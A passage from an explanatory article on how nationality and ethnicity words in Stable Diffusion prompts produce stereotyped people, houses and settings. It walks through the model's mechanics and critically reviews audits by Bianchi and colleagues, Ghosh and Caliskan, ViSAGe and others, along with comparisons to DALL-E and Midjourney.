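# Nationality and ethnicity words in Stable Diffusion prompts and the stereotyped people and settings they produce

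## How Stable Diffusion turns a nationality word into a picture

Stable Diffusion is a text-to-image model, a program that produces a picture to match a typed description called a prompt. Researchers at LMU Munich and the company Runway developed it with computing power that the startup Stability AI donated, and the first public version came out on 22 August 2022. Unlike DALL-E and Midjourney, its best-known rivals at the time, it was free to download and ran on a home computer with a decent graphics card.

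A nationality or ethnicity word in a prompt changes more than the person's face. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) found that a request for an Ethiopian man and his car produced an image of poverty, while the same request for an American man did not. Other researchers have since measured the effect on faces, clothes, houses, streets and landscapes. They disagree about whether it comes from the training images, the model itself, or both.

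An identity descriptor is a word or phrase in a prompt that names a person's nationality, ethnicity or region, such as "Ethiopian" or "from India". The setting is everything in the image other than the person or object the user asked for, including buildings, roads, vegetation, light and surrounding objects.

### From the prompt to the pixels

To turn a prompt such as "a photo of an Ethiopian man with his house" into a picture, Stable Diffusion uses three neural networks in turn: a text encoder, a denoising network and a decoder.

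The text encoder splits the prompt into words or pieces of words and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it (768 numbers in the first versions). Those versions use the text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI released in January 2021. One network turns text into embeddings and the other does the same for images. OpenAI trained them together on captioned pictures so that a picture's embedding would be more similar to that of its own caption than to those of other captions. The numbers for "Ethiopian" therefore depend a good deal on the kind of picture that people on the web caption with that word. The encoder processes the prompt from left to right, so the embedding for "house" also depends on "Ethiopian" and "man" when they come before it.

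The picture begins as random noise, set by a number called the seed. The same seed, prompt and settings produce the same picture again. The denoising network removes a little of the noise at a time, usually over a few dozen steps. It works on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, rather than on pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) presented this design, the basis of Stable Diffusion, in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. They used the latent because denoising full-size pictures took too much computing. In version 1, a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels, which is 786,432 numbers, shrinks to a latent of 64 by 64 by 4, or 16,384 numbers.

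To train the network, the developers took a captioned picture, compressed it, added noise, and had the network predict the noise they had added. The training objective is the average squared error of that prediction:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the true noise, $z_t$ the noisy latent at step $t$, $c$ the embeddings of the caption, and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's prediction. The objective rewards the network for using the caption in whatever way helps to reconstruct the picture, regardless of fairness or accuracy about countries. If houses in pictures with "Ethiopian" in the caption tend to have thatched roofs, expecting thatch lowers the error.

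The words enter the picture through cross-attention, a calculation that the network repeats in several layers at every denoising step. Rombach and colleagues write it as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

$Q$ holds one row of numbers (a query) for each location in the latent. $K$ and $V$ hold one row each (a key and a value) for every word in the prompt, and $d$ is the length of the queries and keys. The product $QK^T$ scores how well each location matches each word. For each location, softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the location receives the weighted average of the words' values. A word with a high weight strongly influences what appears at that location.

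A noun's weights are often easy to match to an object in the picture. In *A-STAR* (2023), a study of this mechanism, the weights for "cat" and "bird" fall on the cat and the bird. No single object corresponds to "Ethiopian". The word's weight at the roof may be small, but softmax never makes it exactly zero.

After the last step, the decoder expands the latent into pixels in a single pass.

### What the guidance scale does

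Left to the procedure above, the early models follow prompts rather loosely. Nearly everyone who uses them therefore turns on classifier-free guidance. At each step the network makes two predictions of the noise, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the software combines them:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + s\,\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\right]$$

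The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for the empty prompt and $s$ is the guidance scale. The prompt has no effect at $s = 0$, and at $s = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Users usually set $s$ well above 1, and 7.5 is a common default. If the network predicts 0.2 for one number in the latent without the prompt and 0.3 with it, then at a scale of 7.5 the software uses 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95, far above both predictions.

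Raising the scale exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. The pictures fit the words more closely, and pictures from different seeds tend to look more alike. The network can make the empty-prompt prediction because CompVis, the Munich research group behind version 1, left out the caption in 10% of cases during the later rounds of training.

The guidance formula multiplies everything the prompt contributes, including details that a nationality or ethnicity word adds without the user asking for them. If "Ethiopian" makes a dirt road slightly more likely, a high guidance scale makes it much more likely. Even a network that had perfectly learned the proportions in its training pictures could therefore produce skewed images when guidance is on. Experiments are needed to show how much this happens in practice.

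### What the prompt leaves open

The nine-word prompt "A photo of an Ethiopian man with his house" does not specify the man's age, clothes or wealth, the material of the roof, the surface of the road, the weather, or whether the house is in a city or a village. The prompt is underspecified, meaning that it leaves open most of what the image must show. The model still has to put something at every location in the image, so it has to generate a roof even though the prompt doesn't describe one.

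When a prompt mentions a house but doesn't describe its roof, Stable Diffusion produces whatever roof its training has made likely, given the words and the rest of the emerging picture. An identity descriptor such as "Ethiopian" can affect the roof in several ways at once. It changes the embedding of "house" inside the text encoder, and it acts directly, through cross-attention, on the locations where the roof will be. The denoising network also fits the parts of a picture to one another, so if the early steps produce a man in a particular style of dress, the later steps tend to surround him with the sort of place where such men stood in the training pictures. Changing "Ethiopian" to "American" can therefore alter the roof, the road and the clothes together. The default image for an identity descriptor is the picture that results when a prompt gives that descriptor and specifies little else.

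Some of this change in setting is unavoidable, and some is accurate, because houses do differ between countries. A model that put every man in the same suburban setting would be no more accurate. Leaving out the nationality doesn't produce a neutral setting either. When Bianchi and colleagues asked only for a front door, the model produced one that looked North American. The model's architecture explains why one word can change the whole scene, but the shift towards poverty has to be explained by what the model learned.

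### LAION, CLIP and the versions that researchers test

The early versions of Stable Diffusion learned from image collections that LAION, a German non-profit, gathered from the web. The largest, LAION-5B, holds 5.85 billion image-text pairs. Version 1 trained on the English-language pairs, in which some countries appear far more often than others, and then on narrower selections from them. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, training began with 237,000 steps on the English pairs at low resolution, followed by 194,000 steps on a high-resolution set of 170 million images. Versions 1.2 and 1.3 added 515,000 and 195,000 steps on images that a separate program had scored as attractive, so the finished model was not shaped by a plain sample of the web.

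CLIP turns up at several points in this story. LAION used it to discard pairs whose text did not seem to fit the image. Version 1 of Stable Diffusion uses its text half as an encoder. And many of the researchers who audit the model use its image half as a measuring instrument: they convert two pictures into embeddings $u$ and $v$ and compute the cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

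which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and falls towards 0 as they have less in common.

Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, compared prompts this way. They made 50 images for each prompt and averaged the similarity over all 2,500 pairings between two prompts' images. They also labelled pairs by eye. Pairs they judged very similar mostly scored between 0.63 and 0.8, and very dissimilar ones below 0.28. These ranges depend on their images and how they measured similarity, so a score of 0.6 in another study may mean something else.

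Ghosh and Caliskan knew that CLIP has its own biases. They justified using it by saying that version 2.1, the one they tested, relies on the same embeddings, and they identified its encoder as CLIP ViT-L/14. But that is the version 1 encoder. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the 2.0 models use a new one, OpenCLIP, which LAION developed. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) confirms this for the whole version 2 line. The similarity scores still have some value because they describe finished pictures, but the error weakens the argument for setting CLIP's biases aside.

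The main versions in the research literature are these:

| Version | Released | Text encoder | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 and 1.4 | August 2022 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | English part of LAION-5B, then subsets with high scores for attractiveness |
| 1.5 | October 2022 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | As for 1.4, with longer training on the last subset |
| 2.1 | December 2022 | OpenCLIP ViT-H | Subset of LAION-5B, selected for attractiveness and filtered for adult content |
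| SDXL | July 2023 | Two encoders of the CLIP type | Not public |
| 3 Medium | June 2024 | Two of the CLIP type, plus T5 | No public list of images |
| FLUX.1 | August 2024 | One of the CLIP type, plus T5 | Not public |
| 3.5 | October 2024 | Two of the CLIP type, plus T5 | No public list of images |

Version 2 changed the training data as well as the encoder. Stability AI reported that its adult-content filter had removed many pictures of people from the training data for 2.0, which made people harder to generate, and that it loosened the filter for 2.1. If 1.5 and 2.1 depict a nationality differently, the cause could be either the encoder or the data.

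SDXL (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) has a denoising network three times as large as earlier versions' and adds a second text encoder. Versions 3 and 3.5 replace the older denoising network with a transformer in which text and image information influence each other, so the account of cross-attention above fits them only roughly. Their third text encoder, T5, is a Google language model trained only on text, so what it encodes about "Ethiopian" comes from writing rather than photographs. FLUX.1 is a separate model from Black Forest Labs, a company that several of Stable Diffusion's original developers founded after leaving Stability AI.

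As of late 2026, the current version of Stable Diffusion is still 3.5. Stability AI's product page, *Stable Diffusion 3.5*, calls it the company's most powerful image model and also offers SDXL. Stability AI advertises that 3.5 depicts people with varied skin tones and features without elaborate prompting, but this claim doesn't cover settings such as houses and roads. In *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5*, the company said it had deliberately allowed more variation between seeds, so vague prompts might give less predictable results. Black Forest Labs has released new models faster. It published *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) on 3 December 2026, so audits of FLUX.1 concern a model several generations old.

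### Stereotype, homogenisation and amplification

A stereotype is a fixed association between a group and a trait or scene that people apply to the group's members regardless of how much they differ. It can be true of some members. Many Ethiopians live in rural houses, and a single picture of one such house is not a stereotype. The pictures become stereotyped when the model produces that house for nearly every Ethiopian it depicts.

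Homogenisation makes a group's members or places all look alike. It often accompanies stereotyping, but either can occur without the other. A hundred pictures of the same modern apartment block in Addis Ababa would be homogenised without repeating the stereotype of African poverty. Varied pictures of huts, tents and shacks would still repeat that stereotype.

Amplification means that a skew in the output is larger than the skew in some baseline, and writers on the subject use two baselines. Bianchi and colleagues mostly mean the real world: for them, stereotype amplification is the exaggeration of real correlations between social identities and social roles, sometimes until the correlation seems universal. They also cite earlier work on language models that exaggerate biases beyond the rates in their training data, which is a different charge. A little arithmetic shows how the two are connected.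 Let $p_{\text{world}}$, $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_{\text{gen}}$ be the share of a country's houses with mud walls in reality, in the training pictures and in the generated pictures. Then

$$p_{\text{gen}} - p_{\text{world}} = (p_{\text{gen}} - p_{\text{data}}) + (p_{\text{data}} - p_{\text{world}})$$

The left side is amplification beyond the real world. The first bracket on the right is amplification beyond the training data, and the second is the skew already in that data.

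Suppose, with invented figures, that the share of houses with mud walls is 30% in reality and 60% in the training pictures. A model that generates mud walls 60% of the time overstates the real share by 30 percentage points but matches its training data. At 90%, it exaggerates both. At 45%, it still overstates the real share, but by less than the training data does. The developers' notes for version 1, of which GitLink hosts a copy, describe the model as one that "mirrors biases" in its training data, which implies that its share would be about the same as the data's. Outsiders can check this directly only where they can examine the training pictures, which in practice means versions 1 and 2.

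## What changes in the picture when only the nationality changes

Bianchi and colleagues, ten researchers, most of them at Stanford University, gave Stable Diffusion prompts that differed only in the word for where a man came from. They posted first results in November 2022, less than three months after the model's release, and published a much revised version in June 2023 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness in computing. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the default settings of diffusers, a free software library for running such models, so classifier-free guidance was on.

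The first version of the paper compared an American man with an African man, which sets one country against a continent. The published version used three nationalities (American, Ethiopian and Iraqi) and three wordings (the man alone, with his car, and with his house).

### Men, cars and houses

Bianchi and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a man with his car and changed only the nationality. The American man stood beside a shiny new car, while the Ethiopian and Iraqi men had broken ones. The researchers found similar patterns when they asked for the man with his house, or for the man alone. "An Ethiopian man" often produced someone who looked malnourished, and "an Iraqi man" sometimes produced scenes of war or military force, though none of the prompts mentioned money, hunger or soldiers.

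The Iraqi pictures show that the effect is more than a general link between foreign countries and poverty. "Ethiopian" and "Iraqi" each added something specific to that country's reputation. If both words had only made the scene poorer, the two men on their own would have looked much the same apart from their faces and clothes.

Bianchi and colleagues did not report how often these stereotypes appeared. They printed two randomly chosen pictures for each of these prompts, and their only indications of frequency are the words "often" for malnourished Ethiopians and "can" for Iraqis and war.

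Two pictures are too few to show how often the model draws a broken car. Let $p$ be the share of the model's pictures of an Ethiopian man's car in which the car is broken. The chance that two random pictures both show a broken car is $p^2$, which is above 5% when $p$ is above about 0.22. A model that draws a good car three times out of four would therefore still produce two broken cars out of two about 6% of the time.

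Combining the three nationalities gives somewhat stronger evidence. Suppose all four Ethiopian and Iraqi pictures show a broken car and both American ones show a good car. If nationality made no difference, the two good cars would be equally likely to appear in any of the 15 possible pairs of pictures, so the chance that both would be in the American pictures is 1 in 15, or about 7%. That is suggestive, but a hundred pictures per prompt would have been far better. If all 100 showed a broken car, we could be fairly confident that $p$ was above 97%. The researchers did generate 100 pictures per prompt for their tests of occupations and household objects.

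Choosing the pictures at random kept the researchers from picking the worst car, but they still selected the prompts, and they openly set out to present striking cases. Ethiopia has a dramatic reputation abroad for famine, and Iraq for war. Results for three nationalities can't show what happens with "Portuguese" or "Vietnamese".

Bianchi and colleagues defend their use of examples by arguing that nobody yet understood these models well, and that close study of individual cases is a sensible way to start on something unfamiliar. They also argue that examples get people to act, quoting earlier research that vivid examples of a harm are "a powerful means of creating risk consciousness", often more so than statistics. Finally, they wanted to counterbalance the attractive pictures that fill the websites where people use image generators.

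These are good reasons to publish examples, but not to infer a frequency from them. If a vivid picture persuades people more than a count does, as the second reason assumes, readers are likely to overestimate how common such pictures are. The researchers' later policy brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2023), is less careful than the paper. It reports that the model "yielded broken-down, dilapidated cars for Iraqi or Ethiopian men", without mentioning how many pictures this is based on.

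Because the prompts differ in a single word, any consistent difference between two large sets of pictures must come from that word. We can conclude this without the training data or a census. A difference between just two pictures could come from their seeds, which change the picture even when the prompt is the same.

Comparing pictures of different countries can't establish that the pictures are wrong, however many are used, because representative photographs would also show older cars and simpler houses in Ethiopia than in the United States. That explanation works less well for the malnourished men, since most Ethiopian men are not malnourished. Still, "often" would need to be replaced with a number before anyone could compare it with the real rate.

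### Household objects with and without a region

For the published version the researchers added a test with more pictures and no people at all. They took household objects from a list of 117 that other researchers had used to test object-recognition systems, which turned out to work poorly on images from low-income countries. For each object they generated 100 images with each of four prompts: "a photo of [object]", and the same words followed by "in North America", "in Asia" or "in Africa". (A preprint version of the paper misprints this list and gives "in Africa" as the wording of the Asia prompt. The published version is clear.)

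They then used CLIP to turn every image into an embedding. For each object and each region $c$ they averaged the 100 embeddings into one:

$$\bar{v}_c = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} v_{c,i}$$

Each image from the plain prompt, with embedding $u$, got the label of the region whose average was closest to it:

$$\text{label}(u) = \underset{c}{\arg\max}\ \cos(u, \bar{v}_c)$$

The label was North America for 100% of backyards, 99% of front doors, 99% of armchairs and 96% of kitchens. Without a regional bias, each of the three labels would appear about a third of the time. The images for "in Africa" differed most from the plain ones, and Bianchi and colleagues describe them as stereotypes of poverty. The poverty in the earlier pictures therefore doesn't depend on showing an African man.

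These percentages are much firmer evidence than the pairs of cars, but they measure only relative similarity. The policy brief describes 99 percent of front doors as "North American in style" because 99 of the 100 doors were closer to the average of the model's own pictures of North American doors than to the averages for Asian and African doors. A door with cosine similarities of 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79 to the three averages counts the same as one with 0.90, 0.60 and 0.50.

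Europe, South America and Oceania were not among the options, so a typical French door would probably have been classed as North American. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) provides a check because it compares individual countries. For most of the everyday situations it covers, such as parks, food and weddings, the images from prompts without a location came closest to those for the United States and Germany. That suggests a Western default rather than a specifically American one. The developers of version 1 had already warned in their Hugging Face model card that "white and western cultures are often set as the default", which they connected with the English captions of the training images. The model card for version 2.1, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.1*, repeats the warning.

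The phrase "in North America" creates a less obvious problem. Someone who posts a picture of a front door in Ohio is unlikely to caption it "a front door in North America", so the model may have learned very little from those words. If adding them hardly changes the picture, the North American images will stay close to the plain ones, whatever those look like. Using real photographs of doors from each region, or place names that people use in captions, would have avoided the problem. The researchers say the printed examples do look American, so this probably isn't the whole explanation, but near-perfect scores such as 99% and 100% may be partly due to the wording.

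The encoder used to measure the objects is also less closely related to Stable Diffusion than the paper implies. Bianchi and colleagues used the image encoder of a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32, which is not part of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Yet they call CLIP the core component of Stable Diffusion and write about how "the model represents" a picture.

The default is still not neutral. *AI image generators tend to exaggerate stereotypes*, in Science News Explores, points out that more than 90 percent of people live outside North America. Bianchi and colleagues likewise note that most of the world's front doors and kitchens are outside North America. Whether a short English prompt should produce a cross-section of the world's doors is a question of values, but when a user types "a front door" and gets a suburban American one, the image reflects a country the user didn't specify.

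### Asking for a mansion

Users who dislike the default image can write a counter-stereotype prompt, which explicitly asks for something else. Bianchi and colleagues tried three such prompts for the African man and his house.

The prompts "a photo of an African man and his fancy house" and "a photo of an African man and his mansion" still produced what the researchers describe as a simple hut or broken structure. With "a photo of a wealthy African man and his house", the house stayed the same, but the man now wore a suit. The researchers object to the suit as well, because it makes a Western garment the sign of wealth.

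These prompts avoid the main weakness of the comparison between countries. The user has asked for a mansion, so a hut is the wrong picture regardless of how many Africans live in mansions. The "wealthy" prompt is the weakest of the three because the adjective describes the man, and the man did change. To get the house right, the model would have had to apply "wealthy" to the house as well, whereas "fancy house" and "mansion" describe the house directly.

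Because "a poor person" had produced dark-skinned faces, Bianchi and colleagues also tried "a white poor person". Most of the faces were still dark-skinned, with a few features such as blue eyes added. Many of the faces for "a white terrorist" had long beards like those the model gave to "a terrorist". Adding "from diverse cultures" produced more varied software developers and flight attendants, but 100 pictures each of "exotic" and "terrorist" faces still followed the earlier stereotypes. The researchers suspect that the model had learned "diverse" to mean different from white Americans, though they didn't test this.

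They conclude that the model is "fundamentally unable" to separate poverty from Blackness. At least part of the failure could be because early versions of Stable Diffusion were bad at combining ideas in general. The developers' model card lists this as a known limitation and gives the example of a red cube on top of a blue sphere. A model that can't reliably match "red" to the right object may also fail to match "fancy" to the right noun.

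A mirror-image prompt, such as "an American man and his mud hut", could separate the two explanations. If the model failed to draw the American's hut as often as it fails to draw the African's mansion, the cause would be weak prompt-following. If it drew the hut easily but still failed to draw the mansion, the cause would be the association of Africans with poverty.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, repeated the prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and SDXL, with 50 images for the fancy house. They found that SDXL could partly separate "African" from poverty when prompted to, and attributed this to its greater capability. Some of the failure in 2022 therefore seems to have come from a general weakness at following prompts, which later models did better.

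The default images did not improve in the same way. With prompts that named only a nationality or a continent, Wu and colleagues found stereotypes in the people, objects and backgrounds of all three versions, and the images for "Ethiopian" remained stereotyped even in SDXL. A better model lets users override the default more easily, but only if they notice it and know what to ask for instead.

Bianchi and colleagues searched Google Images for "African man and his mansion" to check whether the model might have lacked such photographs to learn from. The search returned a man in opulent African-style clothes in front of an ornate house. They point out that even this search engine, which critics had long accused of bias, returned such a picture, and they conclude that Stable Diffusion shows more stereotypes than the standards for stock photos allow.

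The search shows that such photographs were on the web, but it isn't a fair comparison of the two systems. A search engine only has to find one matching photograph among billions, while Stable Diffusion has to generate a new picture from what it learned from all of its training images, and rare examples may have little influence. The search also doesn't show that this photograph, or others like it, was in LAION with a caption that mentioned Africa and a mansion. A fairer comparison would count the mansions in the first hundred search results and in a hundred pictures generated from the same words.

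### DALL-E and Midjourney

Stable Diffusion 1.4 was a free model with few safeguards, so competing models might have produced fewer stereotypes. OpenAI had filtered and rebalanced DALL-E's training data to reduce bias, and had blocked prompts it considered dangerous, but it did not fully disclose how these measures worked.

DALL-E's safeguards against bias seem to have helped with faces. When Bianchi and colleagues asked it for people in various occupations, they got a range of skin tones. But settings still varied with the nationality or place named. "An African man standing next to a house" produced a simpler and more worn house than the same prompt with "American". A family in Kenya was shown with signs of poverty that a family in California lacked, and a car in Ethiopia differed from a car in California in the same way. California is a weak comparison because it is one of the richest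 parts of a rich country, so representative photographs would also show some of the contrast. For household objects, as with Stable Diffusion, prompts that named no place gave pictures most like those for "North America".

The researchers then used one prompt to ask for the African man and the American man beside a single house. DALL-E drew an American-looking house in good condition. They take this as further evidence that the model can't separate race, nationality and wealth.

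The result has a simpler reading that doesn't involve wealth. There is one house and two men, so the house can't match both. The word "house" alone tends to produce an American one, and "American" in the prompt makes that more likely. Testing whether wealth matters would require many pictures using two nationalities, one rich and one poor, that are both far from the default. All of the DALL-E examples come from the first page of results, so at least nobody searched through hundreds of images to find them.

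Another DALL-E example includes the kind of control the mansion prompts lack. The prompt "A disabled woman leading a meeting" produced an image of a visibly disabled woman listening while someone else led. When "blonde" replaced "disabled", the woman led the meeting. The model could evidently draw a woman in charge, so the failure had to do with the word "disabled" rather than the difficulty of the scene.

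For Midjourney, the other big commercial rival, the best evidence on nationality comes from journalists. In October 2023, Rest of World's *How AI reduces the world to stereotypes* reported a test using five subjects: a person, a woman, a house, a street and a plate of food. The journalists adapted each subject to China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and the United States. They generated 100 images per prompt, 3,000 in all, whereas Bianchi and colleagues printed two for each nationality. According to their description of the project for the Online Journalism Awards, they also put the full set online, so readers can check their choice of examples.

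Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, a US policy research organisation, told Rest of World that the effect was to flatten "an Indian person" or "a Nigerian house" into a particular stereotype. She added that even stereotypes that aren't negative reduce variety. Midjourney did not respond to requests for comment.

The American pictures illustrate Kak's point. For "an American person", Midjourney drew 94 women in 100 images, while for each of the other five countries most of the people were men. A single picture of an American woman isn't demeaning, but a set with 94 women in 100 images misrepresents Americans as a group. Bianchi and colleagues treat the American pictures mainly as the standard from which the others depart. The Midjourney count shows that the standard can be a narrow stereotype too, and that a nationality word can change the gender of the person depicted as well as their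 surroundings.

Midjourney can also fail at counter-stereotype prompts. AlgorithmWatch's *Some image generators produce more problematic stereotypes than others* describes a small study in The Lancet in which researchers asked Midjourney for a dark-skinned doctor treating a light-skinned child and got colonial clichés instead. But AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, also complains that such reports tend to look only at Midjourney, when some other generators make a serious effort to vary their output. Similar results from three companies' models make it unlikely that the pattern is specific to Stable Diffusion, but they don't show that it is equally strong in all three, because nobody in these tests gave every model the same prompts and counted the results the same way.

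## Audits of generated people

Bianchi and colleagues showed that a nationality word can change the entire setting around a man, but they printed two pictures per prompt, too few to show how often this happens. Later audits generated far more images and measured them. In *ViSAGe*, Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024) checked pictures of people of 135 nationalities against a list of known stereotypes. Ghosh and Caliskan compared pictures of "a person" with pictures of people from named countries. In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) sorted pictures by appearance and then looked at which ethnicity words had produced them. The researchers in these audits prompted only for a person, so their results concern faces, bodies, clothes and whatever happens to be in the background.

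| | Jha and colleagues | Ghosh and Caliskan | Luccioni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion version | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.4 and 2, plus DALL-E 2 |
| Identity descriptors | 135 nationalities | 27 countries, 6 continents | 16 US ethnicity terms |
| Images | 15 per nationality | 50 per prompt | 10 per prompt and model |
| Comparison | Stereotypical against random attributes | One prompt's images against another's | Images for different ethnicity words and for jobs |
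| Measured by | Human annotators, then CLIP | CLIP, checked by eye | BLIP, a model that answers questions about images |

### Where the list of stereotypes came from

The stereotypes in ViSAGe come from *SeeGULL*, a text dataset that Jha, Davani and colleagues (2023) built with the help of language models. They started from 100 known stereotypes about nationalities, each a pair such as "Italian, gangsters". They gave PaLM, GPT-3 and T0 two of these pairs at a time and asked for more. Together with a parallel exercise on Indian and US states, this produced 80,977 candidate stereotypes.

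Many of the candidate pairs were noise, so the researchers kept those that the models associated most distinctively with one country, about 1,000 per world region. They showed each pair to three annotators who lived in that region. The annotators judged whether the stereotype was common in society, not whether they agreed with it. At least one annotator recognised 7,750 of the pairs as stereotypes, and all three recognised 1,171.

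A second group of annotators came from the same regions but lived in North America, and they often gave different answers. All three in North America recognised "Colombian, poor" as a stereotype, but only one of the three in Latin America did. Two in North America recognised "Nepalese, mountaineers", but none in South Asia did. The dataset therefore records what some people believe about a nationality, and those beliefs vary with where the people live.

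An audit that uses such a list can detect only the stereotypes on it. *SoS* (2026) applied SeeGULL's visual stereotypes to newer image generators, with prompts in several languages. With Chinese prompts, FLUX's pictures covered 61.9% of the list's Chinese stereotypes. With Finnish prompts they covered none, but the list has only one visual stereotype for Finns, the sauna. The generators often drew snowy forests for Finnish prompts, and Stable Diffusion put trees in more than 68% of its pictures. An audit based on SeeGULL alone would not count those forests as a stereotype.

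### Counting stereotypes in the pictures

For ViSAGe, Jha and colleagues first removed attributes that a picture can't show, such as "kind" or "talkative". Three annotators rated all 1,994 attributes in SeeGULL, and the researchers kept the 385 that all three considered visible. These included obvious ones like "sombrero", but also "poor", which viewers can only deduce from cues such as clothing.

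They then gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 three plain prompts for each nationality, such as "a photo of [nationality] person", and generated five images with each. Annotators saw every image with a set of attributes, half from that nationality's list of stereotypes and half random visual attributes that SeeGULL doesn't connect with the nationality. They ticked the attributes they thought the image showed and drew a box around the part that showed each one. Three annotators judged each of the 40,057 pairs of an image and an attribute.

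If the annotators saw attribute $a$ with pictures of group $g$ on $n$ occasions and ticked it $k$ times, its likelihood is

$$L(a,g) = \frac{k}{n}$$

For "poor" and Bangladeshis, the likelihood is 0.5. With 15 pictures and three annotators, $n$ would be 45 and $k$ would be 22 or 23. Jha and colleagues take this to mean that about half the pictures showed poverty, but the likelihood would be the same if one annotator saw poverty in every picture, another in about half of them and the third in none. Even if about half the pictures did show poverty, 15 is a small sample, so the share among all the pictures the model could generate might be anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters.

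To find out whether a group's pictures are stereotypical overall, the researchers averaged the likelihoods of its stereotypical attributes and divided by the average for the same number of random ones:

$$\theta_g = \frac{L(\text{stereotypical}, g)}{L(\text{random}, g)}$$

For Japan, the averages are 0.12 and 0.06, so the ratio is 2. Across all nationalities, stereotypical attributes were about three times as likely to appear as random ones.

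The published tables cover 105 groups, because the researchers left out about 30 that had only one visual stereotype. Across those tables, the average likelihood was roughly 0.12 for stereotypical attributes and 0.04 for random ones. Annotators therefore ticked a typical stereotype about one time in eight, clearly more often than chance. But most of a nationality's listed stereotypes were absent from most of its pictures, so the result doesn't mean that three quarters of the pictures were stereotypes.

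The ratios for single countries are much less reliable than the average. The paper highlights Nigerians, whose pictures were 27 times more likely to show stereotypical attributes than random ones. The stereotypical likelihood was only 0.08, but the ratio is large because annotators rarely marked the random attributes, which had a likelihood of about 0.003. For Mexicans, the stereotypical likelihood was 0.20, more than twice as high, but the ratio is only 2.17 because annotators also marked the random attributes more often.

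The ratio of stereotypical to random likelihood becomes infinite when nobody ticks a random attribute. This happened for 20 groups, including Togolese people, whose stereotypical likelihood was 0.35, and Ecuadorians, whose likelihood was 0.01. Subtracting the two likelihoods would have avoided this problem. The difference is about 0.37 for Sudanese people and about 0.08 for both Nigerians and Norwegians.

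Eighteen groups have ratios below 1, meaning that random attributes appeared more often than the stereotypes. France and Spain are among them, with Spain at only 0.12. The tables list "Nepali" at 5.94 and "Nepal" at 0.62. Since the country is the same, the tenfold difference must come from the wording, the attributes on each list, or chance. This ratio is therefore not a reliable way to rank nationalities.

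The likelihoods also depend on what counts as a stereotype. The attributes that annotators ticked most for Sudanese people were "dark", "thin", "skinny" and "underweight". Dark skin is accurate for most Sudanese people, and annotators could tick all three of the other words for one thin man. The likelihoods therefore mix accurate features with exaggerations. "Underweight" is the more worrying result, and Bianchi and colleagues similarly described malnourished Ethiopian men.

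The annotators lived in the United States, although they identified with different nationalities. They weren't told which nationality the prompt had named, but they could often have guessed it from the attributes. Somebody who sees "sombrero" and "festive" next to a picture will probably think of Mexico, and may then tick other attributes they associate with Mexicans. One sign that this happened is that an ethnic slur is among the most likely attributes for Mexicans. A picture can't show a slur, so the annotator must first have decided that the person was Mexican. Mixing in equal numbers of attributes from several nationalities' lists would have made guessing harder.

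The paper leaves open whether "poor" came from a person's clothes or from the wall behind them. The dataset that Jha and colleagues released includes the boxes annotators drew, which other researchers could use to check.

### How offensive the pictures are

Some stereotypes are worse than others, so the researchers also gave each nationality an offensiveness score. They used ratings from SeeGULL, for which three annotators judged how offensive each attribute would be as a generalisation about a group, from −1 (not offensive) to 4 (extremely offensive). "Terrorist" scored 4, "poor" 2.3 and "rich" −1. A group's score is its stereotypical likelihood multiplied by the average rating of the stereotypes that annotators found in its pictures:

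$$O(g) = L(\text{stereotypical}, g)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} O(a_i)$$

where $m$ is the number of those stereotypes and $O(a_i)$ the rating of each.

Depictions of people from countries in Africa, South America and South East Asia scored higher for offensiveness. Depictions of Jordanians, Uruguayans, Gabonese, Laotians and Albanians were the most offensive, and those of Australians, Swedes, Danes, Norwegians and Nepalese people were the least.

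Jordan's place at the top doesn't follow from the formula and the published likelihoods alone. Its stereotypical likelihood is about 0.02, so even if every stereotype had the maximum rating of 4, its score would be no more than about 0.1. Bangladeshis, whose likelihood is 0.26, would score higher with an average rating of just 0.4. The researchers normalised the scores before mapping them, which may have changed the order.

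One weakness of the ratings is that all the raters lived in North America. Another is that they rated words rather than pictures, so a dignified portrait of a man in worn clothes gets the same 2.3 for "poor" as a demeaning one.

### Stereotypical pull

The second half of ViSAGe examines stereotypical pull, which Jha and colleagues define as a model's tendency to produce a group's stereotype even when the prompt is neutral or asks for a non-stereotypical trait. They generated three sets of images for each nationality: default ("a Bangladeshi person"), stereotyped ("a poor Bangladeshi person") and non-stereotyped ("a rich Bangladeshi person"). They then calculated the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of each pair of sets.

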